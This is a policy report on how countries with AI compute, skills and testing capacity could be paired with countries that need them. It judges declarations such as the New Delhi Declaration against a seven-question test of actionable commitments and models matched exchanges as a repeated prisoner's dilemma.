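# Pairing Countries That Have AI Capacity with Countries That Need It: How Declared Cooperation Becomes Matched Commitments

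## AI capacity, who holds it and who asks for it

AI capacity is the computing power, data, skilled people, models and testing ability a country needs to build, adapt, run and check artificial intelligence systems. A few countries have a great deal of it and most have little. Since 2024 governments have declared several times that countries with more should help those with less, usually without settling who would help whom, or with what. Pairing is one way to settle this. It links a named country that has AI capacity (the holder) to a named country that wants some (the receiver) for a stated exchange of support. A holder may also be a group of states, such as the European Union, and a receiver may be a rich country that is short of chips.

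### What capacity consists of

In July 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent the General Assembly a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), that separates the foundations of AI capacity from its enablers. The foundations are compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), data sets, models, and skills. The enablers are a national AI strategy and cooperation with other countries.

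A country needs a modest amount of compute to adapt an existing AI model and a very large amount to train a new advanced one. Both require steady electricity and a good internet connection. The data have to cover local languages and local subjects such as farming or health. A country doesn't have to build its own models, because some developers publish theirs for others to adapt. The people with AI skills include the few who design models, the engineers who fit a model to a task, and the much larger number who use the results at work.

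Oddly, this inventory has no separate entry for testing. A health ministry that buys a foreign diagnostic system has to find out whether it works on the ministry's own patients and in their languages, which takes tools and training. Guterres comes closest to addressing this when he asks for conditions that allow safe experiments and for officials who can write rules for AI.

### How unevenly countries hold it

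Compute is the most unevenly distributed part of AI capacity. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining fifth or so. In July 2026, the UN's new scientific panel on AI said that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns* (2026). The two figures probably differ because the panel counted the compute behind leading systems, whereas Epoch AI traced AI chips in general through customs records.

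Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government that offers compute to another country may therefore have to buy it first or persuade a company to give it.

Some states do own large machines, alone or with private partners. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 85 of them in China in 2025, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. Latin America and the Caribbean had 8, the Middle East and North Africa 3, and South Asia 2. Wealth alone does not guarantee AI capacity. Epoch AI noted that by May 2025 Germany, Japan and France, longtime leaders in scientific supercomputing, played only marginal roles in AI clusters.

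Data centres are distributed in a similarly uneven way, though counting them is a less reliable measure of capacity. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. India, the most populous country, has 153. A small data centre counts the same as a large one, so China can rank behind the United Kingdom while having far more compute.

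AI models tend to come from countries with more compute. American institutions released 50 of the models that Epoch AI judged notable in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions 5. Institutions in Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom released one each.

Places that lack AI hardware can still have skilled people, and this mismatch is one of the better arguments for sharing. In *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, Alexander Tsado and Celina Lee (2024) examined how 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network for AI talent, got their compute. They found that 1% had graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) on their own premises. Another 4% rented them over the internet, and most of that group could afford only about $1,000 a month. The other 95% worked on ordinary laptops or on a free Google service that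 limits use. The 5% figure is a rough guide to the continent, because the sample is one platform's membership, Lee co-founded that platform, and Tsado co-founded a group that works to bring GPUs to Africa. Still, most of these data scientists had the training to use a GPU but didn't have one.

National strategies are the weakest measure of AI capacity and the easiest to acquire. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had none, as did 84% of the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most fragile economies, according to United Nations figures. The gap has begun to close. More than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, Stanford HAI found, though it warned that its data show what governments have published, not what they have carried out. Even so, the UN panel found in July 2026 that fewer than a third of developing countries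 had a strategy, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. This is a practical problem for countries seeking AI capacity, since a strategy is where they set out what help they want.

### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, according to their compute, data, workforce, international links, strategy and digital economy.

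| Tier | Typical position | What the next step takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | No strategy, or none with a plan behind it; unreliable power and connections; very few specialists | A minimum of compute, data and skills; the ability to reuse existing models; a phased plan; a national AI centre |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; basic compute in universities or government; early pilots | More compute; a choice of priority sectors; useful cases that build confidence |
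| 2, "AI ready" | Mid-scale compute, such as a national data centre; some start-ups; stronger university courses | Larger compute and data systems; AI in general economic planning; money for start-ups |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms and advanced cloud services; wide use in public and private sectors | The hardware and skills to train large models; frontier research |
| 4, "AI developers" | Home-grown foundation models; large domestic compute | Continued access to varied data, new uses and markets abroad |

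According to the last row, even the strongest countries want something from the others, which gives receiving countries something to bargain with.

Guterres expected the lowest two tiers, 0 and 1, to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, though he did not assign countries to tiers. Private investment in these tiers usually falls short because returns are too low for the risk. He suggested that these countries supplement a small local installation with cloud services and fund it through domestic revenue, philanthropy or aid.

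To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which is the minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national strategy and links with other countries, that it needs to begin. He expects this minimum to be about the same scale everywhere at first. A country that has it can run pilots in its public services, give lawmakers the knowledge to regulate, build data sets about its own conditions, keep more of its graduates, and take a real part in international talks on AI.

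Suppose a ministry of agriculture in a tier 0 country wants a phone tool that recognises crop disease from a photograph. A suitable image model may well be free to download, but the ministry also needs several thousand labelled pictures of local crops, a few engineers who can adapt the model, a server or a cloud account, reliable power, and a rule about who may keep farmers' data. A tier 0 country lacks most of these at once, so supplying only one achieves little. Unreliable electricity alone can stop the project. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) reports an average of 87 blackouts a year in sub-Saharan African countries, compared with one in North America.

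The weakness of the minimum is that Guterres does not say how many GPUs, engineers or data sets it includes. A holder who wanted to supply the minimum to a particular country could not tell from his definition what to send, and nobody could later certify that the country had it.

### What receivers ask for

Help between countries mostly takes three forms. Compute support gives the receiver processing power through remote access to the holder's machines, cloud credits, or hardware installed in the receiving country. Training support covers courses, placements and exchanges for engineers, researchers and officials. Evaluation support is help with testing AI systems, through tools, staff, access to a model, or joint tests. Data and models matter too, but countries share them less often this way because a receiver can download an open model without help, and the data it most needs are usually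 about itself.

Requests are easier to find for some kinds of AI capacity than for others. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), from the UN Development Programme (UNDP), reports that by July 2026 UNDP had completed 26 national assessments of AI readiness, in part because governments wanted them, and had 10 more under way. Guterres reported growing demand for help with writing strategies, with basic digital systems for public services and with support for start-ups. Engineers and founders, by contrast, ask for GPUs. Governments may put strategy first partly because UN agencies offer strategy advice, so a list of official requests is a poor guide to what a country's own researchers would choose.

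### Pairing and its neighbours

Several other arrangements also move AI capacity across borders, and official announcements tend to call all of them partnerships.

The most common arrangement is a commercial sale. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, announced a deal with the chip designer Nvidia to set up Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre for AI work. Stanford HAI's timeline of the year's policy news lists this as "Zimbabwe Partners With Nvidia", although both parties are companies. The customer in such a deal receives what it buys, and neither government takes on any obligation to the other. Governments can still block the sale. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for most exports of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia,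 Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

A pooled fund puts an institution between donors and recipient countries. Donors pay into the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, independent experts review countries' proposals, and funding depends on results. The fund has disbursed more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002, and Guterres modeled his proposed Global Fund for AI on it. Pooling spreads money to places that no single donor would choose, but it leaves no individual donor accountable to a particular country.

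In a network of institutes, every member contributes and benefits. One example is LatAm-GPT, a language model for Latin America. Chile's national AI centre coordinates more than thirty institutions, which contribute data sets under agreed licences and keep control of them, as Sharma and Munga (2026) describe in *South-South AI Collaboration*. No single member holds the capacity, and the participants are mainly universities and research centres rather than states.

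Pairing closely resembles ordinary aid, but it also requires the recipient to contribute something in return. Germany's development agency, for example, runs a five-module course that teaches foreign officials how to govern AI, with exercises on procurement and on assessing the effects of algorithms. The United Nations account of the course includes no contribution from the recipients. Under a pairing, that contribution may be as modest as releasing staff to attend, paying for the electricity or publishing the results.

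Two cases come close to pairing. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing, a public facility, shares its capacity with researchers across southern Africa, but it offers this to the region as a whole, and no single neighbour has a stated claim on it. Brazil's farm-research agreements come closer. From the 1970s Brazil signed bilateral agreements with countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal, and its agricultural research agency, Embrapa, sent technical missions and supported new research centres. Yields improved in some regions. Elsewhere, methods that Embrapa had developed for Brazil's savannah degraded the soil and strained water supplies, until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them to use less water. Sharma and Munga conclude that adapting what a partner provides often takes skills the receiver already has. If that holds for AI, pairing will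 work least well in the tier 0 countries that need it most, unless they receive training along with the machines.

### How sharing became a declared aim

The current declarations go back to September 2024, when the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Guterres had convened, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries in every region could understand AI's uses, adapt models to local needs and join international work. The experts judged that no existing fund had both the scale and the mandate for this. They also proposed that governments and companies pool contributions in kind, such as expertise and access to infrastructure.

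In the same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. Its most concrete instruction on capacity asked the Secretary-General, rather than the states that adopted it, for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. Contributions would be voluntary, and the Assembly had only to consider the options. Guterres delivered them in July 2025, including a scheme to match in-kind gifts, such as compute credits, with countries that request them.

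The Compact also envisaged a scientific panel, which the Assembly created on 26 August 2025, according to the OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). In its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026), the panel argued that the divide concerns a country's capacity to influence how AI develops as well as its access to the technology. It counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no active part in the main discussions of AI governance. Governments had already met in February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, which produced the New Delhi Declaration. The Compact had asked Guterres for options almost two years before the panel's launch on 1 July 2026. At the launch he told governments not to wait and promised that he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity, according to a United Nations transcript.

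## What makes a commitment actionable

The proposals that Guterres promised "soon" have no due date, so nobody can say that they are late. A declaratory commitment states an intention but leaves open who must do what by when. An actionable commitment is specific enough that an outsider, such as a journalist or an auditor, could tell whether the promiser kept it. Specificity doesn't show sincerity, since a government may mean every word of a vague promise or sign a precise one because it has nothing to lose.

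### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three scales to describe how law-like an agreement between states is. Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds the states that make it. A state that breaks a binding commitment owes reparation and cannot excuse itself by saying that its interests have changed. Precision is how unambiguously the wording defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, to apply and interpret the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

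Obligation, precision and delegation vary independently. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties, but mostly to general exhortations. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol bound them to detailed rules but delegated little. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Cold War governments wrote moderately precise terms but made clear that none of them were legally binding.

Actionability depends mostly on precision. The promise to "provide for high labor standards", which the United States, Canada and Mexico made to each other in a side agreement to their trade pact, is very imprecise. Abbott and colleagues write that many treaty provisions are so general that nobody can meaningfully assess compliance, so a binding treaty can still be declaratory. A non-binding memorandum can be actionable if it names a quantity and a date.

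Vague wording does more harm in international agreements than in national law. A national legislature can forbid reckless driving and let judges decide case by case what counts as reckless. Few international agreements have a court to interpret them, so the governments that made a promise usually decide for themselves what it meant.

Delegation can make up for imprecise terms. The European Economic Community's original competition rules were mostly imprecise, but its courts and Commission had the authority to interpret them and over time produced a rich body of law. Two countries could likewise leave the number of GPU hours (one AI chip working for one hour) out of their agreement and let a joint committee set it each year. *The Concept of Legalization* treats delegation as one part of legalization, whereas *The Concept of International Delegation* treats it separately, partly because exact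 rules make an agreement more law-like but may leave a third party with less to decide. If the parties neither fix an amount now nor agree on who will set it later, whoever is paying will decide.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that one could still ask whether more legalized agreements work better. Similarly, it makes sense here to judge whether a commitment is actionable by its terms alone, and to treat delivery, meaning support that has reached its users, separately.

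### Seven questions

The three scales cover law in general and leave out budgets and exchange, both of which matter when one country supplies another. This report therefore uses its own working test, which has no official standing. Its seven questions are who, how much, by when, paid from what, in return for what, checked by whom, and what happens after a failure.

Take an invented example. A holder announces that it will "expand access to compute for partner countries". Each answer adds something to this sentence.

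1. **Who?** The holder's national computing centre will supply one named university in one named country. Until then no country has grounds to complain, since each may suppose that the holder meant somebody else. The European Union answers this question when it links each EuroHPC Antenna, a national access point, to a particular supercomputing centre abroad.
2. **How much?** The university will get 200,000 GPU hours, or about 23 GPUs running day and night for a year. The holder also has to name the type of chip, because an hour on an old one does much less work.
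3. **By when?** Access runs from January to December 2027. Without an end date, a holder that has delivered nothing can always reply that the hours are on their way, and the university can't time its hiring.
4. **Paid from what?** The money comes from a line in the holder's 2027 research budget. This separates funds that a government has from funds that it hopes to raise, and can expose old spending under a new name.
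5. **In return for what?** The university pays its own engineers and publishes the models it trains. The promise is now a matched commitment, in which each side owes something specific. "Nothing" is also an acceptable answer, as long as the parties state it, but then the receiver has nothing to withhold if the hours don't arrive.
6. **Checked by whom?** An auditor reads the usage logs and publishes the totals every three months. Otherwise only the two parties know what happened, and both may prefer to report success.
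7. **What follows a failure?** The holder adds any hours it failed to supply to the next year's allocation. The consequence need not be a punishment, but the parties should settle it before they have a quarrel.

A commitment is actionable if an outsider can judge whether the holder kept it. The outsider needs to know who owed how much by when, and needs access to the facts. The source of the money, what the holder gets in return, and the consequence of failure mainly affect how likely the holder is to deliver. An offer of 200,000 hours with no budget behind it is actionable but quite likely to fail.

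### The New Delhi Declaration and its charter

The New Delhi Declaration came out of the fourth in a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. When the summit closed, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to The National. The list of endorsers from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

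In the short section on sharing capacity, "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers "recognize the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources". They also "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to basic AI resources, support locally relevant innovation and strengthen AI ecosystems.

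The endorsers "recognize" something six times and "take note of" something six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a fairly short document. They come closest to a promise when they say they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. They also look forward to turning their aspirations into concrete actions, but they don't list any.

The Declaration gives no usable answer to any of the seven questions. The promisers are "we, the participants", which includes both Mozambique and the United States without identifying either as a holder or a receiver. The text contains no quantity, deadline, budget, exchange, inspector or remedy. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recalls that Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI at the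 New Delhi summit, but the Declaration does not mention the fund.

The charter has fewer supporters. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, count 25 countries and international organisations as endorsers. The Harvard fellow Jeremy McKey wrote in *India & the Olympics of AI* that the Declaration's signatories endorsed the charter, but in the official text they only took note of it. A state that endorsed it could claim to "promote access" by lending a thousand GPUs, releasing one data set or holding a workshop. All three fit the aim as the Declaration describes it, so the state would judge its own performance, which is the problem Abbott and colleagues identified.

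The summit did produce numbers on other matters, including more than $200 billion in investment announcements and an Indian target of 100,000 publicly backed GPUs by the end of 2026, according to Singh and colleagues. Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI, also promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. These promises come a little closer to being actionable because they have named signatories and a means of checking, though according to the South Centre the check consists of the companies' own reports to a voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process framework.

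Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group on AI resources, presented a more concrete plan for sharing at a summit session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). He proposed Maitri, a platform through which countries would share compute, data and models, and called it non-binding, voluntary and modular. The Declaration does not mention Maitri by name.

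### The UNDP and GSMA partnership

In October 2026 UNDP and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, signed a partnership on AI in Africa. The news site iAfrica reported that they agreed to improve access to compute for "priority AI pilots", connect African talent with practical projects, draw on UNDP's university innovation centres and help local developers deploy and sustain what they build. The work runs through timbuktoo, UNDP's programme for African start-ups, and is linked to a GSMA initiative on African languages. Five governments' digital ministries back that initiative, which is preparing pilot models for Amharic, Malagasy, isiZulu, Pulaar and Kiswahili.

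This partnership is between organisations rather than countries, but it shows that naming a resource helps without being enough to make a commitment actionable. iAfrica considered the compute element "narrower and more testable" than the usual announcement about skills and meetings, which is fair because an outsider at least knows what to ask about. But the partners have published no volume of compute, provider, number of pilots, funding figure or timeline. They could truthfully report that access had improved if one start-up received a small cloud voucher next year.

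| Question | New Delhi Declaration, and the charter as described in it | UNDP and GSMA partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | All endorsers together; no particular holder or receiver | Two clear partners; no known compute provider or list of pilots |
| How much? | No amount | Compute, in no stated volume |
| By when? | No date | No published timeline |
| Paid from what? | No source of money | No published funding figure |
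| In return for what? | No exchange | Operators' networks alongside UNDP's programmes, with no known condition linking them |
| Checked by whom? | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is public |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing | Nothing, as far as is public |

The GSMA had already announced a collaboration with operators and African research groups in October 2025 to fill gaps in "data, compute, talent and policy" for language models (GSMA, 2025). That December, it drew up terms of reference that gave compute its own workstream, and all work packages were due to run only until its MWC Kigali event in 2026. A year after the collaboration began, the UNDP agreement restated the compute aim with no public end date.

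UNDP can be more exact when it runs a programme itself. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) invited African innovators to a six-month scheme, from October 2025 to March 2026, with places for 20 ventures that already had a market and 100 at an earlier stage. Both groups were to get cloud or GPU credits and technical mentoring. Anyone could check in April 2026 whether the scheme had supported that many ventures. The GSMA partnership may set similar figures when it opens for applications, and a signing ceremony may be too early for them. Until it does, the partnership remains declaratory.

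### Why specific promises might be kept more often

The argument for specificity has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

The case for specific commitments starts from the claim that specific wording leaves less room for excuses. This is its best-supported step, because the party that makes an international commitment is usually the only one that interprets it. Abbott and colleagues qualify the claim with an example they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may go slower under a sign that reads "drive slowly" than under a limit of 55. An exact figure can limit effort as well as set a minimum. A holder of computing capacity that might have given 300,000 GPU hours out of goodwill may stop at the 200,000 in the contract.

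The next premise is that others will notice a failure. A precise commitment makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The usage logs are on the holder's computers, and a receiver that hopes for another grant has reason not to report computing hours it never received. Noticing a failure therefore depends on who checks whether the hours were delivered.

The promiser must also lose something when others notice that it has broken its commitment. Abbott and colleagues list reciprocity, reputation and damage to valued institutions among the reasons states comply with rules. Reputation probably works least well where the receiver is poor and has few alternative partners. Reciprocity is more dependable if the receiver owes a contribution that the promiser wants, because the receiver can withhold it.

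Finally, the promiser has to respond to that prospect by delivering. Specificity helps here for practical reasons that have little to do with shame. An official can put 200,000 GPU hours into a budget request, give someone the job and order the capacity, but cannot do any of this with a promise of "improved access".

If all four hold, specific commitments should be kept more often than vague ones. But governments can always say that they kept a vague promise, so a simple count of kept promises might make vague commitments look more reliable. A better test is whether more support arrives when the terms are specific, other things being equal. That condition is seldom met, and Abbott and colleagues concede that the causal effects of legalization are very hard to isolate.

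### The compliance debate

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states mostly comply with their treaties, but attributed much of this to treaties that ask for little more than governments would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements offer larger rewards for cheating and so need stronger enforcement. Good compliance without enforcement may therefore mean only that the agreement was shallow.

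For example, a country with AI capacity whose universities already give 40 places a year to foreign machine learning students could promise those 40 places, cite the budget line, invite an auditor and answer all seven questions without spending anything extra.

One way to identify a shallow promise, which commits the holder only to what it would have done anyway, is to compare it with what the holder did before. The budget question helps, because a line that already existed last year shows that the funding isn't new. Even a shallow promise has some value to a receiver, who can plan better around 40 guaranteed places than 40 likely ones.

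Suppose that breaking a vague promise costs a government $1 million in lost goodwill, and that clear terms and a public audit raise this to $2 million. A government that weighs only these costs will now keep a promise that costs $1.5 million to fulfill, which it would otherwise have dropped. It will still break one that costs $10 million, or refuse to sign it. Clear terms and audits can therefore make the difference for small and middling commitments, but large transfers of compute need something else, most obviously a return that the country providing the compute values.

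Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally intend to honour their treaties and that deliberate cheating is fairly rare. They attributed most failures to ambiguous language, limited capacity to carry out an undertaking, and the time that social and economic changes take. They proposed managing the problem through openness, dispute settlement and technical help, and expected little from sanctions.

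On this view, a commitment with an exact deadline can still fail predictably if the country making it lacks the means to carry it out. A receiver that promises to staff a computing centre by June may not find the engineers, and frequent blackouts will disrupt any schedule for using the centre. Holders can also lack the means if they first have to get the compute from a company.

But Chayes and Chayes also blamed ambiguity, which precise terms reduce. Their argument mostly changes the best answers to two of the questions. The answer to "paid from what" should cover the receiver's costs, including electricity and salaries, and the answer to "what follows a failure" might be sending a technician or extending the deadline. Limited means is also a more persuasive excuse from a tier 0 country than from a rich government that announced a figure without asking its finance ministry.

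Chayes and Chayes and their critics disagree about enforcement, but neither side offers much support to a government that prefers vague wording. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) do defend softer agreements. They grant that binding, precise rules applied by a third party have real advantages, but observe that states often prefer agreements that are softer in one or more of these three respects. Soft agreements are quicker to negotiate and limit states' autonomy less. They also allow for uncertainty, and let governments with different interests sign the same text and learn from the result.

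New Delhi fits this account well. The United States and Britain refused to endorse the Paris summit's statement in 2025 but endorsed the Declaration a year later, as did China and Russia. McKey notes that the aim of sharing AI resources was broad enough for both Russia and Ukraine to support. A text that specified GPU hours would have lost many of these endorsers. The charter's 25 endorsers may be an early sign of how fast support shrinks when governments are asked to sign separately.

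Supporters of soft law can also point to the ozone agreements, which went from general exhortation to detailed limits in two years. The human rights regime also hardened, but more slowly, with the binding covenant on civil and political rights coming 18 years after the Universal Declaration of 1948. Other regimes never harden. Abbott and colleagues cite the whaling rules, whose level of legalization stayed about the same even as their substance changed. Whether New Delhi was a first step should become clearer in 2027, when the summit moves to Geneva and governments can either add specific amounts or again only take note.

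Concern for sovereignty also justifies less vagueness than it seems to, because governments can keep a text non-binding and still specify a quantity and a date. The Helsinki signatories, for example, combined a non-binding text with at least moderately precise terms. Uncertainty is a better reason for vagueness, since nobody knows how much compute a ministry will need in 2030. Committing an amount for one year and setting a date to revise it would solve most of that problem.

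### A precise promise that nobody asked for

Suppose a holder offers to install 64 GPUs in a receiver's capital by 30 June, paid for from a named budget, in exchange for a building and a power supply. An engineering firm will certify the installation, and the holder will pay a penalty for each week of delay. The receiver's health ministry had instead asked for help testing a diagnostic system it was about to buy.

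The offer is actionable because it covers every question and an outsider could easily tell whether the holder kept its promise. It may well do harm, though, because the machines would take electricity and scarce engineers away from other work. At the New Delhi session, Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest initiative Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that are underused for lack of suitable data, models or local skills. Brazil's farming methods were similarly unsuited to some African soils.

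The definition is better without an eighth question about whether the receiver asked for the commitment. If "actionable" also meant "useful", nobody could ask how often actionable commitments turn out to be useless, and the hard case suggests that some will. Abbott and colleagues separated the form of a rule from its content for the same reason. The question "In return for what" already screens out some unwanted commitments, since a ministry that must give up a building and a power supply has a reason to refuse. It fails to do so when the receiver is too dependent to say no, or when a minister would rather open a data centre than a testing course. Donors recognised the general problem in the Paris Declaration of 2005, in which they agreed to follow recipients' own priorities for aid.

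Recipients can guard against unwanted gifts by making their requests as specific as the commitments they want. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, has built an index of compute demand for this purpose. Gitau told the New Delhi session that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year and has access to about 5% of that, and described negotiations with UNDP in Italy over 1.5 million hours. A potential provider can accept, reduce or refuse a specific figure like this.

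An exact request for compute hours doesn't guarantee that they will be used. Nigeria ranks highest on Gitau's index of demand because it has many internet users and strong online commerce, but a companion index of readiness for investment shows weaknesses in its power supply and institutions. Even if a holder supplied every hour Nigeria requested, much of the compute could sit idle.

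## Matching: what each side gives, and in what order

Matching links two promises so that each side may withhold its part if the other fails to deliver. Two governments that announce gifts to each other on the same day have not matched them unless one gift depends on the other. In the invented example of 200,000 GPU hours, the university owed salaries and published models in return, but the example didn't specify who would go first or how many hours the models were worth. Both points affect whether the two sides keep their promises.

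### Three forms of matching

In reciprocal investment, either both sides invest in each other's economies, or one invests and the other opens its market in return. In 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to fund data centres in the United States while it bought American chips for data centres at home. Because the two projects are separate, a government can finish the one it wants without meeting its obligation to the other side.

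In co-financing, both sides pay into the same project. Suppose a holder and a receiver each put $20 million into a computing centre in the receiver's capital. Both have a reason to keep paying, because a side that stops leaves its own money tied up in a half-finished building. That reason weakens once the centre opens, because the receiver has the machines by then and the holder can withhold only maintenance and upgrades. Investors also co-finance without governments. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, joined a consortium that bought the American operator Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026).

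Under conditional support, the receiver owes actions instead of money. It might hire engineers, pass a data protection law or bar certain customers from using the machines. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 rested largely on G42's promise to unwind its ties with the Chinese firm Huawei, according to *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Many conditions require little cash, which suits poor receivers. Conditions also leave more to the holder's judgement, because a sincere effort at regulation is harder to measure than a bank transfer.

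### Why each side might keep its word

Matched promises can hold without a court to enforce them, because a side that defaults loses whatever the other was giving it. For this to work, each side must be able to see whether the other has delivered and to withstand the effects of stopping its own contributions. Each must also expect the exchange to last long enough for a stoppage to hurt.

Checking whether a commitment has been kept is harder than it sounds. A country with AI capacity can count the chips it ships, but a customer in a barred country may still rent them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop companies from getting around its chip restrictions in this way, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported. Investment is no easier to check. An investor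 can show that it paid for a data centre, but not that the centre wouldn't have been built without its money.

G42 has a partial answer to the problem of remote users. It is piloting the Common Operating Picture, a system that uses cryptography to track every workload on its machines and gives American partners a live view, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised it as a voluntary framework. Because it is voluntary, G42 could presumably stop running it when American officials most wanted to see the logs.

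A threat to stop may also not be believable if stopping would do too much harm to the side making it. A receiver that has moved its tax system onto the holder's machines can't easily walk away from them. Holders get locked in too. In EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank, saw "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. A side that is locked in may notice a breach, complain and carry on, and its partner will learn to expect that. It helps if the injured side can hold back one delivery. That does it less harm than ending the whole exchange, so the threat is more believable.

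If an agreement has a fixed end, neither side has anything to lose by defaulting in the last round, so both may do so. Each side can foresee this, so neither has a reason to deliver in the round before, or, by the same logic, in any earlier round. Partners can avoid much of this problem by setting a date for renewal instead of closure. Elections are harder to plan around, because a new government may end the exchange however well its partner has behaved, and a partner that expects this has less reason to behave well.

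### A worked exchange

An invented example illustrates these conditions, with amounts that could be in millions of dollars. In each round, both sides act at the same time. The holder supplies support that costs it 4 and is worth 10 to the receiver, and the receiver gives a return that costs it 3 and is worth 6 to the holder.

| | Receiver gives its return | Receiver gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder gives its support** | Holder gains 2, receiver gains 7 | Holder loses 4, receiver gains 10 |
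| **Holder gives nothing** | Holder gains 6, receiver loses 3 | Neither gains or loses |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by giving nothing, whatever the other does. If both give nothing, the holder misses out on a gain of 2 and the receiver on a gain of 7.

Now let the exchange repeat. After each round there is a chance *p* of another, and one breach ends the exchange for good. The expected number of rounds, counting the present one, is 1/(1 − *p*). A holder that always keeps its word therefore expects to gain 2/(1 − *p*) in total, while a holder that breaks it takes 6 now and nothing afterwards. Keeping its word pays only if

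2/(1 − *p*) ≥ 6, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

The receiver compares 7/(1 − *p*) with an immediate 10, so it keeps its word if *p* is at least 0.3.

Each side will honour the deal only if the chance of another round is at least what it gives up divided by what it gets, which is 4/6 for the holder and 3/10 for the receiver. If that chance is one half, the receiver would honour the deal and the holder wouldn't, so the exchange collapses even though both would gain from it. As another round becomes less likely, the side that gains least in proportion to what it gives is the first to stop honouring the deal.

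Both thresholds rise when breaches are harder to detect. If a breach has only a 50% chance of being detected, *p* must be at least about 0.46 for the receiver and 0.8 for the holder. A side that cannot stop cooperating is in an even worse position. If the receiver has to keep giving its return whatever happens, the holder gets 6 a round by defaulting and 2 by delivering, so it gains by defaulting however likely another round is.

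The order of delivery also matters. If the receiver must deliver first in each round, it can no longer gain by cheating, because the holder would see that the return was missing and send nothing. But the holder already has its 6 when it decides whether to respond, so it still needs a *p* of at least 2/3. If the holder goes first, only the receiver can gain by cheating, and the exchange survives as long as *p* is at least 0.3. The side with the weaker motive to cooperate, here the holder, should therefore go first. But holders usually have the stronger bargaining position and will tend to insist that the receiver go first.

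Smaller rounds help too. If a yearly exchange has an even chance of surviving to the next year, that chance is too low for the holder when both sides act at once. Splitting the exchange into quarterly instalments, with an equal risk of collapse each quarter, raises the chance of reaching the next instalment to about 0.84, which is enough. Older aid compacts did something similar with tranches, instalments that a donor releases when the recipient meets agreed conditions.

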